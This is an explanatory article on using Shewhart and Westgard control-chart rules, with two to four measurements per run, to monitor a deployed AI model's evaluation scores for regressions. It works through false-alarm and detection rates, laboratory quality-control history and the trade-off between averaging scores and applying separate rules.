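# Shewhart and Westgard control charts with two to four measurements per run: can they monitor a deployed model's evaluation scores for regressions?

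## What is a control chart, and what would it plot for a deployed model?

A control chart plots successive measurements against a centre line and limits based on the process's past variation. Factories began using these charts in the 1920s and medical laboratories in the 1950s to decide whether a new measurement differs from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a company's deployed AI model answered 80% of a fixed set of test questions correctly last week. The company then made an update, meaning a deliberate change to the model, its prompt, its settings or the software that serves it. This week the model scores 78%, and the company must decide whether to roll the update back. The drop may be a regression, meaning a real fall in the model's performance, or it may be due to chance.

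The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model got worse. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same model can score differently on the same questions. The standard deviation (SD) measures the typical size of this chance variation. If the SD is half a percentage point, a two-point fall is four SDs and chance is a poor explanation, but a fall of that size is ordinary variation if the SD is two points.

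Last week's 80% is also a noisy measurement. If scores are normally distributed with an SD of one point, the difference between two single scores has an SD of about 1.4 points (√2 × 1), and a fall of two points or more occurs by chance about 8% of the time. A control chart instead compares each new score with a mean established from many earlier measurements. If that mean is 80%, a score of 78% or lower occurs by chance only about 2% of the time.

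### Chance causes and assignable causes

The idea comes from Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), he asks the reader to write the letter "a" again and again. No two come out alike, however hard the writer tries, yet one person's letters stay recognisably different from another's. A steady process also varies, but within limits we can predict from past experience.

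Shewhart attributed this variation to chance causes, the many unknown influences that nobody can usefully track one by one. When their combined effect stays constant over time, the process is in control, meaning its measurements vary only by chance around a fixed mean with a fixed spread. An assignable cause, such as a bad batch of material, comes from outside that constant system. Shewhart's working assumption was that engineers can find and remove assignable causes, and they use the chart to decide when to look for one.

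One of Shewhart's own examples resembles an evaluation score because it concerns a proportion. Inspectors checked two types of telephone apparatus every month for a year. For type A, they inspected about 483 pieces a month and found 1.09% defective on average. The SD of a proportion p in a sample of n pieces is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.47 percentage points, so the upper limit at three SDs above the mean is about 2.5%. May (3.0%) and October (2.8%) were above this limit, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. Type B also had a month at 3.0%, but that was within its upper limit, which was near 3.3% because inspectors checked only about 149 pieces a month.

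Shewhart set the limits at three SDs because experience suggested that this was an acceptable economic balance, not because probability theory gave that number. Narrower limits send engineers searching for trouble that does not exist, while wider ones let real trouble pass. The false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution. At most one point in nine from a stable process falls outside three SDs, whatever the distribution, but for independent, normally distributed points the figure is about three in a thousand (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*). This wide gap matters for any quantity whose distribution nobody has examined.

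People use a control chart in two stages, called Phase I and Phase II. In Phase I they collect past measurements, look for outliers and drifts, set aside the points that have a known cause, and calculate a baseline mean and SD from the rest. In Phase II they plot each new measurement against the baseline and investigate when a point falls outside the limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a preparatory stage for deciding what to measure, and a later one for checking whether the baseline still fits.

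Shewhart estimated that a chart with a first-stage baseline of only two groups of four measurements would give false alarms perhaps five times in 100, compared with three in 1,000 with plenty of data.

### How medical laboratories adapted the chart

A factory can measure its product directly, but a laboratory can't check a patient's cholesterol result against the true value, because nobody knows it. According to Westgard QC, a training site for laboratories, Levey and Jennings proposed measuring patients' specimens in duplicate in 1950, but the level differed from one specimen to the next, which made the charts awkward. Two years later, Henry and Segalove measured a stable reference sample repeatedly and plotted each value by itself. Laboratories now call this a Levey-Jennings chart, although according to the site it is really Henry and Segalove's version.

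The stable sample is called a control material. Each measurement of it is a control measurement, and a run is one occasion on which the laboratory checks the system. In *The Levey-Jennings Control Chart*, Barry works through a cholesterol test with two control materials, each measured once per run. The first has a mean of 200 mg/dL and an SD of 4, so its three-SD limits are 188 and 212. The second has a mean of 250 and an SD of 5, so its limits are 235 and 265. On day 5, the controls read 186 and 254. Because the first reading is below 188, the laboratory rejects the run and withholds the patients' results.

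Day 8 is harder to judge because its readings, 209 and 264, are both between two and three SDs high. A laboratory would accept the run under three-SD limits but reject it under two-SD limits. Two high readings together are more suspicious than either alone, and the Westgard rules, named after their inventor James Westgard, check for such patterns. Laboratories often combine several of these rules into a multirule, which signals an alarm if the measurements break any one of them.

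N is the number of control measurements available when someone judges a run. In Barry's example it is 2. Westgard's *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* gives the usual values as 2 or 4, from two materials measured once or twice each. In blood-cell counting, clotting tests and immunoassays, N is often 3. The US regulations in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* generally require at least two control materials of different concentrations each day a laboratory runs a quantitative test on patients' specimens. Cost discourages laboratories from making many more control measurements. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, report the complaint that controls already make up as much as 35% of all measurements, while laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs.

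Plotting single values departed from Shewhart's usual practice of plotting the average of a small group, often four. In the opening example, four separate scores near 78% would all lie inside the limits of 77% and 83%. If the four vary independently, their average has an SD of only half a point, so the limits for the average are 78.5% and 81.5%, and an average of 78% would trigger an alarm.

### From the laboratory to a deployed model

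A chart for the model would plot the evaluation score against the date of each check, with a centre line at the baseline mean. The rest of the laboratory's scheme carries over as follows, though some matches are much safer than others.

| In the laboratory | For a deployed model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Control material: a stable sample with a known expected value | A fixed evaluation set: the same questions with the same answer key | Doubtful |
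| Control measurement: one measurement of that sample | One complete pass through the set, which gives one score | Doubtful |
| Run: one occasion for judging the system | One scheduled check, with N passes | Close |
| Instrument: the analyser | The model with its prompt, settings and serving software, and whatever grades the answers | Close with a fixed answer key; doubtful if another model does the grading |
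| Reagent change: a new batch of the chemicals that the test uses | An update | Doubtful |
| Allowable error: the largest error that would not affect a medical decision | The largest fall in score that the deployer can tolerate | Close in purpose |

N can therefore be two to four passes through one evaluation set, or one pass through each of several sets, provided each set has its own mean and SD.

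The grader belongs in the instrument row because many evaluations use a second model to mark free-form answers, and that model has versions too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer versions of models that score essays. In all five pairs, the severity of the marking shifted by more than chance would explain. A change in the grader alone could therefore lower a company's score on the chart.

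Allowable error is the only entry that past data can't supply. An SD measures how much a score varies, not how large a fall would harm anyone. Laboratories have no generally accepted thresholds either, and Gruber and colleagues leave the choice to each laboratory's director, in consultation with clinicians. A deployer has to make the same choice before the first alarm, or people will have to settle what counts as serious whenever they disagree about an alarm.

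### Unannounced changes and deliberate updates

Monitoring a deployed model involves two jobs, and a control chart suits them unequally.

The first is noticing a change that nobody announced. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in service since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. A fixed version name gives only partial protection, because a provider can change a safety filter, or the rule that routes requests between models, without changing the model itself. The problem also affects hospitals. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues for monitoring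 an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, because its updates often arrive unannounced.

This is almost exactly Shewhart's problem, in which an unknown cause acts from an unknown date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general method, which is to compute a statistic from the results so far and stop the first time it exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare. A basic Shewhart chart is the simplest case. Its statistic is the latest point's distance from the mean in SDs, and its threshold is three.

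The second job is judging a deliberate update, as in the opening example. The company knows the cause and date of the change, and needs to find out whether the update did harm, and how much. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the routine practice, in which developers report the change in a new version's benchmark accuracy as an improvement or a regression. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a more careful scheme, in which the deployer groups test questions by risk, runs each several times, and compares the results with thresholds set in advance before adopting the update. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the decision "version acceptance" and warns that overall accuracy can hide the loss of answers that used to be correct. A question that one version answers correctly and the other incorrectly is called a flip, and two versions with equal scores may differ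 by many flips.

A point outside the limits is evidence of a difference from the baseline, but that difference may not be a fault. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that learn from their surroundings and found that a chart with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning.

Laboratories keep routine monitoring separate from approving a new reagent batch. US rules require them to retest their controls after a complete change of reagents, but *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises against approving a new batch on an isolated control measurement, and prefers a comparison on patients' samples. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the controls missed a large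 change. A technician at a hospital in Nanjing switched to a new reagent batch for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, without the usual check. The two control results barely changed, from 135 to 134.6 and from 449.5 to 445 μmol/L, and no rule gave an alarm. When the laboratory measured 20 patients' samples with both batches, the results differed by 34% on average, and ten of the 20 differed by more than the allowable 12%. Staff caught the problem because several results did not fit the patients' symptoms.

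### False rejection, error detection and average run length

Three quantities describe how well a control rule works, and the opening example can illustrate them. Its baseline mean is 80%, its SD is one percentage point, and its limits are 77% and 83%. It has one independent, normally distributed score a week.

The false rejection rate is the probability of flagging a run although nothing has changed. With these limits it is 0.27%.

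The error detection rate is the probability of flagging a run when a change of a given size has occurred. If the model's true level drops to 78%, for example, a single score will fall below the 77% limit about 16% of the time.

Average run length is the mean number of plotted points up to and including the first alarm. For independent points, it is one divided by the probability of an alarm at each point. While nothing is wrong, it is about 370 points, so weekly checks would give a false alarm about once every seven years. After the drop to 78%, it is about six points, so the company would typically serve the worse model for about a month and a half before an alarm.

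Tighter limits detect a drop sooner but raise more false alarms. At two SDs, the detection rate for the same drop rises to 50% and the false rejection rate to 4.6%, or roughly one false alarm every 22 weeks. Westgard advises laboratories to aim for at least 90% error detection with no more than 5% false rejection. With one score per check, neither pair of limits comes near 90% detection for a two-point drop.

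## How often do the rules raise a false alarm with two to four measurements?

Each extra pass per check gives a chart more evidence, but also another chance for an ordinary score to fall outside a limit. With two-SD limits, a laboratory that goes from one control measurement per run to four raises its false rejection rate from under 5% to 17%. Westgard's multirule was largely an attempt to avoid these false rejections.

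### The six rules and a worked series

Most of the rules have names built from two numbers. The first is how many measurements must cross a limit, and the second is the limit's distance from the mean in SDs. Westgard (2003), in *Internal quality control*, defines the six that matter here:

- **1_2s:** one measurement is more than two SDs from the mean, on either side.
- **1_3s:** one measurement is more than three SDs from the mean, on either side.
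- **2_2s:** two consecutive measurements are more than two SDs from the mean, on the same side.
- **R_4s:** one measurement in a run is more than two SDs above the mean and another is more than two SDs below it. The R stands for range.
- **4_1s:** four consecutive measurements are more than one SD from the mean, on the same side.
- **10x:** ten consecutive measurements fall on the same side of the mean.

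Suppose the company in the opening example now makes two passes per check on its model, which has a baseline mean of 80% and an SD of one point. The scores below are invented so that every rule comes up. We assume the team finds nothing wrong after each alarm and keeps all the scores in the series.

| Run | Scores (%) | Distance from the mean (SDs) | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8, 80.3 | −2.2, +0.3 | 1_2s |
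| 2 | 83.2, 79.4 | +3.2, −0.6 | 1_2s, 1_3s |
| 3 | 77.9, 82.2 | −2.1, +2.2 | 1_2s, R_4s |
| 4 | 79.6, 79.3 | −0.4, −0.7 | None |
| 5 | 78.8, 78.6 | −1.2, −1.4 | None |
| 6 | 78.9, 78.7 | −1.1, −1.3 | 4_1s (with run 5) |
| 7 | 79.5, 79.2 | −0.5, −0.8 | None |
| 8 | 77.7, 77.6 | −2.3, −2.4 | 1_2s, 2_2s, 10x (with runs 4 to 7) |

If the two passes used different evaluation sets, the team would first subtract the mean of its evaluation set from each score and divide by that set's SD. The team could then apply the rules to both scores together.

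Which rule is broken also suggests what has gone wrong. A fall in the model's true level shifts all the scores down, which tends to break 2_2s, 4_1s and 10x. Scores that vary more around an unchanged mean are more likely to break 1_3s and R_4s.

Software may use either of two versions of R_4s. The version above counts measurements beyond the two-SD limits. The other, the range version, gives an alarm if the highest and lowest measurements differ by more than four SDs. Westgard gives the example of +1.5, +2.3, −0.8 and −1.8 SDs, which has a range of 4.1 SDs, so only the range version gives an alarm. With two measurements per run, the counting version gives a false alarm in 0.10% of runs and the range version in 0.47%. The calculations below use the counting version.

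### Classic and modern procedures

In the classic procedure, the 1_2s rule is only a warning. Staff accept the run without further checks unless a measurement falls beyond two SDs. In that case, they apply the other rules and reject the run only if it breaks one of them. Run 1 in the table would therefore pass after inspection, whereas a laboratory using plain two-SD limits would reject it.

The warning step saved labour when people checked paper charts by hand. A computer can check every rule at once, so the modern procedure drops the step, as Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* explains. Run 6, for example, breaks 4_1s, but the classic procedure would accept it without checking that rule because neither of its scores is beyond two SDs.

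The choice makes no difference to 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s within a single run, because no run can break them without a measurement beyond two SDs. For 4_1s and 10x it matters more than the FAQ suggests. The FAQ's claim that these rules are seldom broken without a measurement beyond two SDs is true in the sense that a stable process seldom breaks them at all. But about 54% of the chance violations of 4_1s contain no such measurement, because a normally distributed measurement beyond one SD is still within two SDs with probability 0.857, and 0.857⁴ is 0.54. The classic procedure therefore misses at least that share of them.

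The number of measurements per run determines which rules can be applied within a single run. With two measurements, 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s all fit, while 4_1s needs measurements from two runs and 10x from five, as in Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs of Multirules*. With four measurements, 4_1s also fits within a run, but 10x would need two and a half runs, so laboratories replace it with 8x or 12x. With three, they often replace 2_2s and 4_1s with 2of3_2s (two of three measurements beyond the same two-SD limit) and 3_1s.

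The R_4s rule should never be applied across runs. If a measurement is high in one run and low in the next, the cause may be a shift between the runs, but R_4s is meant to detect extra scatter within a run.

### Where the rules came from

The rules came from computer simulations. In *Performance characteristics of rules for internal quality control*, Westgard, Groth and colleagues (1977) estimated how often various rules would reject a run when nothing was wrong and when the measurements contained a shift, a drift or extra random error. In *Power functions for statistical control rules*, Westgard and Groth (1979) then plotted each rule's probability of rejecting a run against the size of the error. A rule's false rejection rate is the height of its curve at zero error.

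The multirule followed in 1981, in a paper by Westgard, Barry, Hunt and Groth. Westgard later wrote that its aims included standardising how laboratories interpret control results and reducing false rejections. Westgard and Westgard (2011) recall in *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today* that false rejections were a pressing problem on analysers that performed many tests at once, because each test added its own false alarms.

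*Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* (1993) rederived the properties of these rules and found an error in a fundamental formula of the 1977 paper, although the 1977 results were "not seriously wrong". For two to four measurements, the main rates are easy to calculate directly.

### Deriving the false rejection rates

Assume the N measurements in a run are independent and normally distributed, and the baseline mean and SD are exactly right. If each measurement crosses the limits with probability p, all N stay inside with probability (1 − p)^N, so the false rejection rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

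The probability p that one measurement falls outside two-SD limits by chance is 4.55%. Two measurements both stay inside with probability 0.9545² = 0.911, so the false rejection rate is 8.9%. For three-SD limits, p is 0.27% and the false rejection rate with two measurements is 0.54%.

A chart of the run's average has one point per run, so with limits three SDs of that average from the mean, its false rejection rate is 0.27% for any number of measurements N. In SDs of a single score, those limits are 3/√N from the mean, or 2.12 at N = 2, 1.73 at N = 3 and 1.5 at N = 4.

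Now combine 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s at N = 2. A run can break this multirule in only two ways:

1. At least one measurement is beyond three SDs. The probability is 0.54%.
2. Both measurements are between two and three SDs from the mean. If they are on the same side they break 2_2s, and if they are on opposite sides they break R_4s. Each measurement falls in this zone with probability 4.55% − 0.27% = 4.28%, so both do with probability 0.0428² = 0.18%.

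The total is 0.72%.

At N = 4 it is easier to count the runs that pass. No measurement may be beyond three SDs. Any that are between two and three SDs must all be on the same side, and no two of them may be consecutive. Let a = 0.0214 be the probability of landing between two and three SDs on one particular side, and b = 0.9545 the probability of landing within two SDs. The passing runs are those with:

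- no measurement beyond two SDs: b⁴ = 0.8300
- one such measurement, in any of four positions and on either side: 8ab³ = 0.1489
- two such measurements on the same side but not consecutive: 6a²b² = 0.0025

These add up to 0.9814, so the three rules reject 1.86% of good runs. Adding the 4_1s rule rejects a further 0.12%, the runs in which all four measurements are more than one SD from the mean on the same side and no other rule is broken. The false-alarm rate is then 1.97%.

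| Rule | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | 8.9% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| 1_2.5s (limits at 2.5 SDs) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 1_3s | 0.54% | 0.81% | 1.08% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s | 0.72% | 1.25% | 1.86% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s, all within the run | n/a | n/a | 1.97% |
| Average of the run, three-SD limits | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |

With the rules that laboratories prefer for three measurements, 1_3s/2of3_2s/R_4s/3_1s, the rate at N = 3 is 2.1%.

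All these figures count alarms for both high and low scores. A team that cares only about regressions could ignore the alarms for high scores, which would roughly halve the rates for the single rules and for the average.

### Do the published figures agree?

*The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) uses the same formula and gives 0.539% for 1_3s at N = 2. It also reports a simulation of ten million stable runs, in which 1_3s and 2_2s without R_4s raised an alarm in 0.628% of runs. This is very close to the 0.631% calculated above for that pair.

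Westgard's own figures are rougher. According to Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Power Function and Critical-Error Graphs*, they generally come from 1,000 simulated runs for each size of error, and the false rejection rates are uncertain by one or two percentage points. They agree with the table within that margin. Westgard gives 1% or less for 1_3s, and 5% or less for 1_2.5s and for multirules with up to four measurements. With more measurements, the published rates can be too low. For example, Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs* gives 1% for 1_3s with eight measurements, but the formula gives 2.1%.

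Laboratories often quote false-alarm rates for the 1_2s rule. Westgard gives 9%, 14% and "almost 18%" for two, three and four measurements, while the exact values are 8.9%, 13.0% and 17.0%. He may have mixed two false-alarm rates per measurement. The exact rate of 4.55% gives 8.9% for two measurements, and the familiar "1 in 20" gives 14.3% for three and 18.5% for four.

Simple multiplication fits better, though. The 2003 article gives 4.5% for one measurement, and multiplying by two, three and four gives 9%, 13.5% and 18%. This slightly overstates the rate because it counts a run twice when two of its measurements cross the limits. Simulation error is a third possibility, since 1,000 runs leave a rate near 15% uncertain by about one percentage point. Whatever the reason, 1_2s rejects far too many good runs with two to four measurements.

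### What looking back over earlier runs adds

The rates in the table cover one run at a time. At N = 2, a team may also apply 4_1s to the last two runs and 10x to the last five. The chance of four measurements in a row falling beyond one SD on the same side is 2 × 0.1587⁴ = 0.13%. The chance of ten in a row falling on the same side of the mean is 2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.20%. Adding both to the 0.72% for the rules within the run gives a false alarm rate of just over 1%. The true rate is a little lower because some runs break more than one rule.

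In *Repeating the control*, a March 2026 blog post on Westgard QC, Sten Westgard gives a higher false-alarm rate of 3% for the "full Westgard Rules" with two controls, compared with 9% for 1_2s. He doesn't state how many runs the rules cover. If the measurements are independent and the team checks each rule once per run, 3% looks too high, although uncertainty in the simulated curves could explain the difference. His advice to stop using 1_2s, even as a warning, holds with either figure.

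Some look-back rules raise many more false alarms than others. The 6x rule, which laboratories sometimes apply to two runs of three measurements, has a 3.1% chance of a false alarm by itself. For N = 4, 8x adds at most 0.78 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, and 12x at most 0.05. *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) found by simulation that even with one measurement per run, false rejections rose from 0.27% with 1_3s to 0.63% with all five rejection rules.

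Rules that look back at earlier runs also complicate the average run length. Westgard points out that it equals one divided by the false rejection rate only when that rate is the same for every run. With a look-back rule, the chance of an alarm in one run depends on the scores from earlier runs.

With one measurement per run, the 2_2s rule has an average run length of (1 + p)/(2p²), or 988 measurements, where p = 2.275% is the chance of a measurement beyond two SDs on one particular side. This comes from solving equations for two states of the chart. If the last measurement was inside the limits, the next one can't give an alarm. If the last one was outside, the next gives an alarm with probability p by landing beyond the same limit. It lands beyond the opposite limit with the same probability, which leaves the chart one step from an alarm again. Otherwise the chart returns to its ordinary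 state. Dividing one by the chance that any given pair breaks the rule would give 966 instead.

Statisticians call this kind of model a Markov chain. The correction is small for one rule but can be large for several.

### The Western Electric rules

Factories had faced this problem before laboratories did. Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956), which the telephone manufacturer wrote for its own staff, set out rules so that line workers and engineers would read charts in the same way. There are four main ones:

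- One point is beyond three SDs.
- Two of three consecutive points are beyond two SDs, on the same side.
- Four of five consecutive points are beyond one SD, on the same side.
- Eight consecutive points are on the same side of the mean.

They closely resemble Westgard's rules, but they were designed for a chart with one point per occasion, often the average of a small group.

Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, used Markov chains to calculate exactly how long such charts run between alarms. With all four rules, the average number of points before a false alarm on a stable process falls from 370 to about 92 (91.75 in *Shewhart control chart rules*, the documentation for the statistics program Analyse-it). With weekly checks, a false alarm would come every 21 months on average instead of every seven years.

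The four rules together raise false alarms less often than the sum of their rates would imply, because points that break one rule often break another, and a run of high points can keep breaking the same rule for several points in a row. At any given point, the chances that the latest points match the four rules' patterns are 0.27%, 0.31%, 0.55% and 0.78%. Their sum, 1.91%, would give an alarm every 52 points, so the true interval is longer than that.

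The Analyse-it documentation recommends most of the extra rules only while a team is bringing a process under control. After that, according to the documentation, it is often better to keep the three-SD rule for large shifts and add a separate chart that accumulates small deviations over time.

### How many false alarms can a team tolerate?

Even a small false rejection rate adds up over repeated runs. If the rate is p per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

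| Rule | Rate per run | Chance of a false alarm in 52 weekly checks | Expected false alarms in 365 daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the run, three-SD limits | 0.27% | 13% | 1.0 |
| 1_3s, N = 2 | 0.54% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s, N = 2 | 0.72% | 31% | 2.6 |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s, N = 4 | 1.97% | 65% | 7.2 |
| Any rule with a 5% rate | 5% | 93% | 18 |
| 1_2s, N = 2 | 8.9% | 99% | 32 |

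Westgard allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, but he calls 1% or less more desirable and 0.1% better still. At 5%, a team that checks its model every day would get a false alarm about every three weeks on a single chart, and more often with charts for several metrics.

Most of these alarms would probably be false. Suppose a real regression is present in one daily check out of 100 and the rule catches 90% of them. With a 5% false rejection rate, only about 15% of alarms would be real. That share rises to 48% with a 1% false rejection rate and to 77% with a 0.27% rate.

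Staff who see mostly false alarms change how they respond. Westgard and Westgard describe laboratories that repeat a control until it falls inside the limits. As a result, staff learn to distrust the signal and eventually miss real errors. Teams are just as tempted to rerun an evaluation. If a team using 1_2s at N = 2 rejects only when a second, independent run also fails, its false rejection rate drops from 8.9% to 0.8%, but a change that one run would catch 60% of the time is then caught only 36% of the time. Such repeats may partly explain why laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs, the figure Gruber and colleagues report, even though many still use two-SD limits.

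More false alarms may be worth tolerating when a missed regression would do serious harm. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* treats a control rule like a medical test to work out where its limits should be. Let π be the probability that a run contains a serious error, B the benefit of catching it and C the harm from a false alarm. Tightening the limits is worthwhile as long as each additional percentage point of false alarms raises detection by more than ((1 − π)/π)/(B/C) percentage points.

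The paper illustrates this with invented values, π = 1% and B/C = 50, for an error of 2.35 SDs. With these values, the best limits for the average of two measurements have a false rejection rate of 3.8%. If catching the error matters only ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm (B/C = 10), the rate is about 1%.

A 5% rate is therefore defensible for a team that can investigate alarms with little effort and would be badly hurt by a missed regression. Most teams that check daily would do better with 1% or less. At N = 2, they can achieve this with the 1_3s rule, the combined 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s rules, or a chart of the average.

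Westgard recommends a sensitive procedure when an instrument starts up or one of its components changes, and a procedure with few false rejections for routine monitoring. A company that updates its model once a month could check each update with a rule that has a 5% false-alarm rate and expect a false alarm about every 20 months.

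## How large a drop can the rules detect?

With two to four measurements per run, a drop must be roughly 2 to 3.5 standard deviations for the usual rules to detect it 90% of the time in the first run. The exact size depends largely on whether the team judges each score separately or averages them.

### Power curves

A power curve shows how often a rule rejects a run for each size of change. A good rule's curve starts low and climbs steeply.

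Suppose the model's true level drops by δ SDs and stays there, while the scores vary as much as before. Each score has probability q = Φ(δ − 3) of landing below the lower three-SD limit, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. As with false alarms, the 1_3s rule's detection rate is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a drop of two SDs, q is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, so the rule detects 29% of such drops at N = 2 and 50% at N = 4.

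The average of N scores has an SD 1/√N times that of a single score. A fall of δ single-score SDs is therefore δ√N SDs of the average, and a chart of the average with three-SD limits detects it with probability Φ(δ√N − 3). At N = 4, a fall of two single-score SDs is four SDs of the average, and the detection rate is Φ(1), or 84%.

The table gives detection rates in the first run after the fall, under the same assumptions as the false rejection rates.

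| Rule | False rejection rate | 1 SD fall | 2 SD fall | 3 SD fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s, N = 2 | 0.54% | 4.5% | 29% | 75% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s, N = 2 | 0.72% | 6.4% | 41% | 87% |
| Average, N = 2 | 0.27% | 5.6% | 43% | 89% |
| 1_3s, N = 4 | 1.08% | 8.8% | 50% | 94% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s, N = 4 | 1.97% | 18% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Average, N = 4 | 0.27% | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |

The multirules detect nearly as many falls as the average does, but they raise more false alarms. If we narrow the limits for the average until its false rejection rate matches that of 1_3s, it detects 52% of two-SD falls at N = 2 and 93% at N = 4. If we instead match the false rejection rate of the four-rule set at N = 4, the average detects 95% of two-SD falls and 37% of one-SD falls, and the four-rule set detects only about half as many of the one-SD falls.

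When a drop lasts, each new run is another chance to detect it. At N = 2, the three within-run rules detect a two-SD drop by the second run 65% of the time. Also applying 4_1s across the last two runs raises this to 77%, compared with 68% for a three-SD chart of the average. Including the previous run therefore improves detection, although 4_1s is a crude way to do it.

### Why averaging works, and when it fails

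Suppose four passes score 79.2%, 77.7%, 78.9% and 77.8% against a baseline of 80% with an SD of one point. No rule in the four-rule set gives an alarm. No score is three SDs low, the two scores more than two SDs low aren't consecutive, and the first score is less than one SD low. But the average is 78.4%, just below its limit of 78.5%. The separate rules use only which side of a line each score is on, so they discard most of the evidence that all four are low.

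For a single run, no rule detects a fall in scores more often than a lower limit on the run's average, if both have the same false rejection rate. Let z be a score's distance from the baseline mean in SDs. A given z is exp(−δz − δ²/2) times as likely after a fall of δ SDs as it is without one. For N independent scores, these ratios multiply to exp(−δΣz − Nδ²/2), which depends on the scores only through their sum and rises as their average falls. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule rejects a run when this ratio is high, and therefore when the average is low.

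*The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* compared families of rules at N = 2 by moving their limits in small steps. In the 2.35-SD example from the previous section, limits on the average detected 89% of errors with 3.8% false rejections. The best limits on single measurements detected 83% with 6.6% false rejections. The paper suggests that laboratories seldom use averages because they have never asked their software suppliers for them.

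The argument holds only if every measurement shifts by the same amount. If the four scores come from different evaluation sets, an update may damage only the model's arithmetic. If one score falls by four SDs and the other three don't change, 1_3s detects the drop 84% of the time. The average falls by only one SD of a single score, and its chart gives an alarm only 16% of the time. If one score rises while another falls, the average may not change. In *The influences of the between- and within-run components of variation*, Douville, Cembrowski and Strauss (1986) make the same objection to averaging two control materials, because an instrument's error may differ between high and low concentrations.

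Averaging also does little to reduce variation that all the measurements in a run share. If something lowers every score on Tuesday, four passes that day are not much better than one. Douville and colleagues calculated how often an average of four would detect an error of two total SDs, with limits set for 1% false rejections. The detection rate was 92% when all the variation was within runs, but 28%, the same as for a single measurement, when all of it was between runs. By the same formula, the rate is about 48% when the two sources are equal. In the laboratory tests they cite, the between-run SD ranged from 0.3 to 3 times the within-run SD, so the problem is not rare.

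An average is also poor at detecting extra scatter. If the SD of the scores doubles while the mean stays the same, 1_3s raises an alarm in 44% of runs at N = 4, and a chart of the average does so in 13%. A team with several evaluation sets could keep 1_3s on each set and add a chart of the average. At N = 4, the two together would raise false alarms in at most 1.35% of runs.

### How much do the extra Westgard rules add?

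The best published numbers on this come from Walker and colleagues. They simulated one million control measurements for each size of shift, with one control material, and applied the rules both separately and together. They also released their code, which no one had done for earlier simulations of these rules.

| Rules applied together | No shift | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift | 3 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
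| 1_3s | 0.27% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| 1_3s/2_2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24% | 59% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/4_1s | 0.46% | 6.0% | 29% | 59% |
| 1_3s/2_2s/4_1s/10x | 0.55% | 7.7% | 29% | 59% |
| All five, with R_4s | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29% | 59% |

For a two-SD shift, the full set of rules raises the detection rate from 16% with 1_3s alone to 29%, but it also more than doubles the false rejections. Almost all of the gain in detection comes from 2_2s and 4_1s.

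These rates are per measurement. If a team applied all five rules after every pass, and we treat the alarms as independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run would be 1 − 0.9937² = 1.3% at N = 2 and 1 − 0.9937⁴ = 2.5% at N = 4. At N = 2, a team that checks each rule once per run has a slightly lower rate, just over 1%, partly because it doesn't apply 2_2s and R_4s to pairs of scores from different runs.

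When the rules are applied separately, the detection rate levels off at 50% for 2_2s, 25% for 4_1s and 10% for 10x, however large the shift becomes. This is apparently because the simulation restarts the count after each alarm, so 2_2s can give an alarm at most once every two measurements, 4_1s once every four and 10x once every ten. Without the restart, 2_2s should give an alarm at almost every measurement from the second on after a five-SD fall, since nearly all of them would be beyond two SDs.

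We can check this against the smaller shifts. If a measurement crosses the limit with probability q and the count restarts after each alarm, 2_2s takes (1 + q)/q² measurements per alarm on average. For a three-SD shift, q is 0.841, so the rule gives an alarm every 2.60 measurements on average, a rate of 38.4%. The simulation gave 38.42%. The percentages for rules that look back at earlier measurements are therefore long-run alarm rates, and the 50% does not mean that 2_2s misses half of all large errors.

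Walker and colleagues conclude that laboratories should consider a smaller set of rules. They object to R_4s because it adds false alarms and no power to detect shifts. That is true, but R_4s was never meant to detect shifts, and with one measurement per run the simulation had to apply it across runs, which Westgard warns against. They concede that it may help detect extra scatter. Their case against 10x is stronger for large shifts. The rule adds almost nothing to the detection of a two-SD shift, but it raises detection of a one-SD shift from 6.0% to 7.7%. They also object that many laboratories treat a 10x alarm as a warning and then do nothing.

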